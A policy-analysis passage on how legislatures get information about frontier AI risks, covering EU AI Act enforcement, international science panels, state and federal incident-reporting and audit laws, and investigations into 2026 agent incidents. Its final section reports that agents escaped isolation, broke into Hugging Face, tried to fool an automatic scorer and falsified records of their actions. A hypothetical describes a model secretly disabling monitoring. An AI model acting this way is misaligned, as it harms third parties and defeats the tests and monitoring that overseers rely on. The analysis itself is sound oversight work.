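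The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the EU had asked all the major AI companies about their safety and security measures, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Companies risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers don't contain enough information, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

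This gives the Commission a much stronger position than CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, which both test models by agreement with developers. The Commission's main legal weakness is with unreleased models, because the Act deals chiefly with those on the EU market. It is uncertain how far the Commission could investigate a model that a developer used only internally.

The Commission also receives information informally. Its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily told them about that summer's security incidents before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The officials did not say that anyone had told the Parliament. Early notice helps a regulator respond, but it also widens the executive's information advantage over the legislature.

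Outside groups wanted the Commission to use its new powers quickly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years and thought regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The August requests came quickly, within four weeks, but they are only the start of an investigation.

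### What reaches the European Parliament

The Parliament helped write the AI Act but gets little regular information about how the Commission enforces it against particular models. Article 112, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires these reports to the Parliament and to national governments:

- each year, whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI need changing
- by 2 August 2028, whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources
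- by 2 August 2029, how well the Act as a whole is working.

None of them has to mention any particular alert, request or evaluation. The report on the AI Office is due 704 days after the requests of August 2026. The Parliament learned of those requests much sooner because the Commission chose to announce them.

National governments are better informed than the Parliament because they hear about an alert through the AI Board before the AI Office acts on it. The AI Office must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for company documents and its decisions to grant or refuse them. The implementing regulation does not require equivalent reports to the Parliament. The Commission could add that requirement without a new law, but national governments would have to approve the change, as they did the original text.

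Confidentiality rules make the Commission cautious but do not forbid it to inform MEPs. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets, source code and security interests. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds both officials and the panel's experts to professional secrecy. A 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission nevertheless allows MEPs to receive confidential information under secure conditions.

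The same treaty offers a model for how the Parliament could get a stronger right. Article 218 requires that the Parliament be "immediately and fully informed" at every stage of negotiating an international agreement, which is close to the duty the US Congress placed on the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. MEPs pressed for better access to documents from the trade talks between the EU and the United States, and from December 2015 all MEPs could read the confidential texts in a secure room. This suggests that the Parliament can handle commercially sensitive papers, but also that a legal right may not be enough without political pressure, since the talks had been going on for more than two years by then.

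Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) mostly have to request information about AI. The Commission should answer an ordinary written question within six weeks, but it can leave out confidential details. A quarter of MEPs can request a committee of inquiry into suspected breaches of EU law or maladministration in applying it. The committee can call for evidence but cannot punish a witness who refuses to give it.

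The Parliament's technology assessment body, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, consists of MEPs who commission studies from outside researchers. Like POST in Britain, it has no right to demand a developer's documents.

Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties have also set up a joint group to monitor the Act. Its members can question AI Office staff, and they hold many of their meetings in private. There is no public sign that they have seen any company's answers to the August requests or any evaluation results, or that the AI Office has told them whether the scientific panel has issued an alert.

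MEPs have responded faster to information that was public from the start. In March 2025 Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and several colleagues objected to a draft code of practice for general-purpose models because it would have made assessing some serious risks voluntary. Because the Commission had published the draft, they could object while it could still change the text. The Commission could give MEPs a similar chance to respond to an alert by announcing its arrival the same day, even if it kept the model's name secret.

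### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England backed a scientific review of AI safety and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews research on what general-purpose models can do, the risks they pose and how to reduce those risks, but it does not recommend particular policies.

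More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. A core team of writers drafted it. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the text, as did outside reviewers, including some from AI companies. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers had the final say. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The project still depends on a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, for its secretariat.

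British ministers have cited the report in answers to Parliament. It gives ministers and their critics a common set of facts to argue from, but no legislature is known to have amended a bill or reallocated funding because of it.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The second edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so a legislator who consulted it during the June restrictions would have found useful background on cyber capabilities but nothing about Mythos itself. The team had published two short updates in late 2025, so faster reporting is possible.

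### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel must publish one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may add shorter briefs. Its task is to analyse existing research, and it covers only non-military AI. The resolution gives it no right to obtain information from companies or governments.

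More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates in February 2026, and in March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs. The members include Americans, Chinese and a Russian. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

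The UN rules on company ties are looser than the EU's. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but may come from industry. One member, Jian Wang, founded the cloud-computing business of Alibaba, a Chinese company that also develops AI models.

The panel's first output was a preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after it first met. The panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the methods others use to judge their models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It adds that most advanced economies lack technical staff who understand how fast the technology is changing. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act.

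The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on 21 September about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems, 70 days after the attack ended. The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. In the brief, the panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that uncertainty about one was not evidence of safety.

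No national parliament is known to have acted on either publication. The panel presents its annual report at a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups, and its chairs can answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Legislators can read the reports but have no formal role in this process.

### Are panels more credible?

The main argument for a panel is that people who distrust one another may trust it. A Republican and a Democrat, or an American and a Chinese official, might each dismiss the other side's experts but accept a finding that both sets of experts had signed. The evidence for this is mixed at best.

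The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus, but the United States then objected to the members' appointment. Its representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer, and called the selection nontransparent. Her first complaint is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, which gives it no authority over anyone. The second is stronger, because the UN's own bodies reviewed the candidates. The United States also reportedly declined to endorse the second edition of the International AI Safety Report after backing the first. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but that will probably not change the minds of American legislators who share their government's suspicion of international bodies.

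Other governments have been more receptive. On the day the UN panel released its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief came out too late to have persuaded them, so the declaration shows an existing demand for such evidence rather than the panel's influence.

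Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want the UN panel to succeed but are among its sharpest critics. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they point out that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The EU panel already does part of what they ask by publishing each expert's declaration.

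They also object to how the panel handles disagreement. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between members with strong, opposing views. The September brief did better on one question, recording that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It would have been more useful if it had also said how many members held each view and why. An EU alert would raise a similar problem, since 31 members could approve one over the objections of 29, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish the dissent.

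A panel's wording can also influence which questions legislators ask. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief on the Hugging Face attack treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. A committee relying on the brief might ask how OpenAI trained its agents, whereas the brief's critics would have it ask who approved the test and who should pay for the damage. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the panel did call poor cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But legislators would want answers to both sets of questions.

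The three groups also overlap. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. His standing probably helps all three recruit good people and get attention. However, a legislator who reads the same warning from all three should not count it as three independent findings.

The Office of Technology Assessment took a year or more to complete an assessment, but the UN panel wrote a preliminary report in about four months and a brief in ten weeks. That is fast enough to inform a bill on how developers should test and contain their agents, though too slow for a dispute that lasts only a few weeks.

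Lack of access is the more serious objection. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warned against relying on developers to assess themselves, then based much of its account of AI capabilities on developers' own figures or closely related ones. The panel had few alternatives because it cannot demand other data. It could write about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed reports in August. If OpenAI had kept the attack secret and Hugging Face had never noticed it, the UN panel would have had nothing to analyse. The EU panel could at least have asked the Commission to demand the records, but only if its members had reason to suspect that they existed.

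## Laws that make developers report and submit to audit

A law can make a developer report an incident that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier models, and Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. In all three states, incident reports go first to the executive branch. Two federal proposals would send them to the US Commerce Department.

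### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

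Different people receive different information:

- The public can read a large developer's safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model, due no later than the model's release. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they removed and why.
- The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of their discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
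- The same office receives confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.
- The Legislature and the governor receive an annual report from 1 January 2027, in which the office anonymises and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General sends them a similar report on disclosures by employees.

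SB 53 also allows, but does not require, the office or the Attorney General to forward an individual incident report or an employee's disclosure to legislators, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This provision leaves out the summaries on internal use, and the annual report does not have to cover them. Those summaries are the state's only regular source on models that the public cannot yet see, and they stay with the emergency office unless legislators ask for them.

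Few events count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only as deception, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it did.

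SB 53 also does not require developers to tell the state about most development decisions, such as starting or pausing a large training run. Legislators can check the published framework for how the company intends to decide whether to use or release a model, and compare that with what they later learn the company did.

Employees could fill some of these gaps. The law protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not list legislators among those recipients, and other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

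### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act aligns some key definitions with California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that had the same deadline.

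New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version of the law that Hochul first signed. A company that spends two weeks deciding whether an event qualifies might report it no sooner in New York than in California.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department regulates banks and insurers and already makes them report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has some experience with incident reports. According to Fisher Phillips, the office will also register developers, charge them fees to fund its work and publish annual reports on AI safety risks. The fees could pay for specialists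 who understand the developers' reports.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

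The annual audit is new among the states. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. If a company's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the audit could confirm that staff ran the test before each release, but not necessarily that the test was difficult enough to reveal the danger.

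The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on the publication of audit results, so legislators should be able to read at least part of the results without relying on an agency to pass them on. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is only 0.015% of that revenue, so bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

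### An incident on 5 January 2027

Suppose that on 5 January 2027 a model in internal use at a developer switches off a monitoring program and hides this from staff, who discover it the same day. Nobody is hurt, but the company immediately concludes that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident in California. Assume that the incident also qualifies in New York and that the company takes all the time the laws allow for reporting.

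| Who learns of it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | 20 January 2027 (15 days) | 8 January 2027 (3 days) |
| Legislature, through an annual report | 1 January 2028 (361 days) | 1 January 2028 (361 days), if the office reports on that date |
| Public, if the state publishes the annual report at once | 1 January 2028 (361 days) | 1 January 2028 (361 days), on the same assumption |

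California's first annual report is due four days before the incident, so the incident would go into the second. If the emergency office finished the first report late, that report might include the incident, and legislators would learn of it sooner. The date for New York is an assumption, because the law will have been in force for exactly a year by then.

Under New York's shorter deadline, the agency learns of the incident 12 days earlier, but the legislature learns of it no sooner. By January 2028 both legislatures would normally have finished their 2027 sessions, California's in September and New York's in June. Members could have passed a year's laws and budget without knowing of the incident. The California agency could prevent this by forwarding the report on the day it arrived, and the company could also announce the incident itself.

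Aggregating the reports would then remove most of the detail. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the state received four reports in 2027, legislators might learn that there had been four incidents, three involving deception and two involving internal use. They could not tell whether one company was responsible for all four, or whether the same model had repeatedly deceived its developer. The office might merge even these categories to keep the companies anonymous.

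The original report might not be much more informative, because a short description need not include how long the model went unmonitored or what the company changed afterwards. To find out, a legislature would have to hear of the incident and question the company while staff still remembered what happened and had the records. Even a two-line notice that named no company, sent to the responsible committees within days, would let members know there was something to ask about.

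### Two federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworks the draft's core provisions on frontier models.

Both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to check developers' safety practices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure:

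1. An organisation applies to CAISI's director with a plan describing its tests and methods. The director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
2. Each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires a licensed organisation within a year of the law's enactment, and has an audit every six months after that.
3. The developer gives the organisation timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose narrow limits to protect trade secrets, but the organisation must describe any important limit in its report.
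4. The organisation sends its report to CAISI. Within 30 days the developer sends its own response, with the organisation's signed opinion on whether the planned corrections are adequate.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the organisation has seven days to tell CAISI.

Step 3 would give these private auditors a stronger right of access than CAISI has under its voluntary agreements.

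Besides checking compliance, auditors would have to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing so. An information-only body leaves similar judgements to elected politicians. The draft requires auditors to reach a conclusion, rather than only report the evidence on each side and leave the weighing to others.

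Even simpler terms may take years to define. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed AI framework, points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers more finely. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Large frontier developers must have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, and very large ones must also use a licensed verification organisation.

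| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the past year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
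| Main reports to Congress | A yearly aggregated report on incidents, and yearly recommendations | Each emergency order, and reports twice a year |
| Comptroller General's report | Barriers to AI innovation, once | Auditors' independence, every year |

Under the draft, Congress would get its first report on incidents by 1 January 2028, anonymised and aggregated as in California. CAISI would also publish periodic summaries of the audits. Each year, it would send two congressional committees an assessment of the security-relevant abilities that models have or may soon have. The assessment could help members prepare for a model before its release, if officials wrote it candidly.

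State attorneys general could see more than Congress, because the draft lets them opt in to receive the incident reports and audits themselves, while the committee that wrote the law sees the audits only in summary. The draft exempts audits from the Freedom of Information Act, but that Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee could still ask for them. The Government Accountability Office could probably demand them from the department too.

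The FRONTIER Act would create a power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive every order issued under it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under such a law, Congress would have directly received the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

For incidents that lead to no order, the AI Incident Reporting Act would do more to inform Congress than either proposal, because its notices of serious incidents would not have to wait for a periodic summary. They would go to congressional leaders and to the relevant committees, whose staff can follow up. The notices would be more useful if the department sent them quickly and named the model.

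Trahan and Obernolte's draft would also protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law to a member or committee of Congress. It appears to cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even when they involve no violation of law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, left this protection out.

### When developers pay their auditors

Under both proposals and the Illinois law, the developer chooses its auditor. The developer would normally also pay for the audit, so an auditor that reports embarrassing problems may lose a client.

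The best evidence on this arrangement comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, in which each plant hired its own auditor, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent checks put the true figure at 59%.

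For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked a sample of their readings and later paid them partly for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

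The federal proposals adopt some of these safeguards:

- Rechecking: the draft would let CAISI's director order extra audits to reproduce an earlier finding.
- Money: verification organisations would have to disclose their funding, and the FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer and its compliance auditor to hold a financial interest in each other.
- Licences: the department would have to revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakened its work.

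Neither proposal assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. This omission is serious because perhaps only five companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's test for hiring a verification organisation, so an organisation that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its possible clients. The draft lets CAISI charge large developers fees to cover its costs. Congress could extend those fees to pay the auditors, and have CAISI or another body assign auditors to developers. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat if only two or three organisations were qualified, but regular rotation would still stop a developer from keeping a lenient auditor.

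A certificate that protects a developer in court would make the conflict of interest worse. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The federal draft gives legal protection to the auditor instead. Nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Auditors might not be able to get insurance without this protection, but it would leave the threat of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful.

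The draft may also discourage auditors from admitting their own mistakes. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level, even if the auditor had warned about the problem. The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this by protecting an auditor that identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make.

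The main advantage of government testers over private auditors is that they have no clients to lose. But CAISI needs developers' consent to test their models, and officials can halt its reports. Licensed auditors would have a legal right to see a company's records, and would look at how it makes decisions as well as what its models can do. They would still send their reports to the Commerce Department, which could leave them unpublished, and an auditor that criticised a company the president favoured might worry about losing its licence.

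Private audits and government tests would serve as checks on each other only if someone outside the Commerce Department could compare them. The Comptroller General's yearly report on auditors' independence under the FRONTIER Act is a good start, but it would be more useful if he could also compare a sample of the audits with CAISI's results.

### Replacing the state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, was part of the political bargain from the beginning. According to the Institute for Law & AI (2026), Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemptive AI bill before he persuaded Trahan.

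The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would let them regulate what happens after a model is released. DLA Piper thought it could apply to the frontier AI laws of all three states. Requirements to report on internal use would be especially at risk of being blocked.

Under the draft, preemption would begin the day the law took effect, but CAISI would have up to 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For the first six months, an incident involving an unreleased model might not have to be reported to anyone. Unless Congress renewed them, the federal duties would lapse after three years, leaving only about two years of audits.

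The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would still override the core of the three state laws. Federal reports that stay inside the Commerce Department could replace Illinois's published audit results.

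Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker for frontier models, because few small businesses train them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws already similar enough to amount to a national standard. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and that states may act faster than Congress, so the states could still diverge.

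Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who has written his own frontier AI bill, told the same panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He was criticising the FRONTIER Act for what he described as a three-year preemption, though others read the introduced text as having no end date. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

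Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and keep more protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by 29 November. The wording will matter, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72 hours are clearly stricter than 15 days, but it is harder to compare a published audit with a more thorough unpublished one.

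The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Neither committee is known to have approved the bill by early December 2026. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The California and New York deadlines will therefore almost certainly apply to an incident on 5 January.

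## Outside investigators and the 2026 agent incidents

In August 2026, three researchers from two nonprofits published an account of how AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The researchers had no legal right to see OpenAI's records. OpenAI invited them in, chose the period they could study, and could remove non-public information from their report. Members of Congress from both parties still relied on the findings because the other detailed accounts came from companies involved in the incident.

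### The break-in

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents found ways to communicate with one another and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the computer systems that run Hugging Face's services.

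Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. Agents running on an unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two nonprofits to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They agreed terms on 29 July. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked with them under contract.

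Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in some detail:

- Questions: the two sides agreed on seven, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
- Period: OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts that the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.
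- Records: OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.
- Limits: the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the main model. OpenAI said that it had closed the model to its own researchers too.
- Publication: the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, but a statement at the top of the report would tell readers if it had cut something important without an agreed explanation.

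The published statement says that OpenAI cut nothing else of importance beyond what the report itself points out.

The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for and received about 200 more. On a second visit, in early August, they tested how complete this collection was. They took a random sample of 100 messages between agents, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message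 board.

If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have used less than a third of the evidence. The investigators found the gap because they could test the data themselves and were prepared to publish its limitations. But OpenAI had no obligation to provide the missing evidence. When the investigators first proposed a broader set of records, on 3 August, OpenAI said it would take too long to assemble and preferred to go ahead with what they had.

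Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour developed during training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They had also agreed not to assess how well the company investigated the incident.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to judge the behaviour they reviewed charitably. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The overall pattern is fairly reliable because it appears in so many records, but individual anecdotes are less so.

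### Two reports on one day

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims, though a legislator could easily have taken their report as confirmation.

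The reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI reported that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

A company might store test answers more securely to deal with agents that look for them. Agents that try to deceive the scorer are more worrying, because developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute all depend on test results to judge whether a model is safe.

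The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents that had used the main message board. About 700 of those had joined the attack, many while recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's own actions, all of them small-scale experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

OpenAI's report is more informative about the company's own conduct. Staff traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents in a cyber evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in began the next day. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could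 have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI itself therefore published the most embarrassing facts about its decisions, and it deserves some credit for that. But nobody outside the company has publicly checked whether the account is complete. Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, and the investigators described those instructions without reproducing them.

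### How Congress used the findings

Before the incident, Congress learned about unreleased models partly through private briefings. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their advanced cyber models, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In such briefings, the company decides what to mention. When House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing about the break-in on 31 July, they had to work largely from what the company had already disclosed.

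On 10 August a group of House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after their deadline, and referred them to published material, including the METR and Redwood investigation. Casar (2026) replied on 2 September that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for releasing the records. He wrote that OpenAI had not handed over the logs, although Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that it had provided some.

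OpenAI had thus used an investigation that it helped to define as part of its answer to Congress. Casar was able to use it too. He repeated the figures on the number of agents and then listed questions that nobody had answered, including:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission
- whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident
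- what had happened to the data and passwords that the agents took.

The investigators had stated plainly what they had not examined, which made such a list easier to write. European Commission officials partly answered the second question when they said that OpenAI had told them early.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, and asked whether it had refused the investigators anything they requested. He also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts, apparently written by OpenAI's agents over several weeks, that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. Those researchers worked from public traces, which shows that outsiders with no access can sometimes find what an invited investigation leaves out, but only if the agents leave public evidence.

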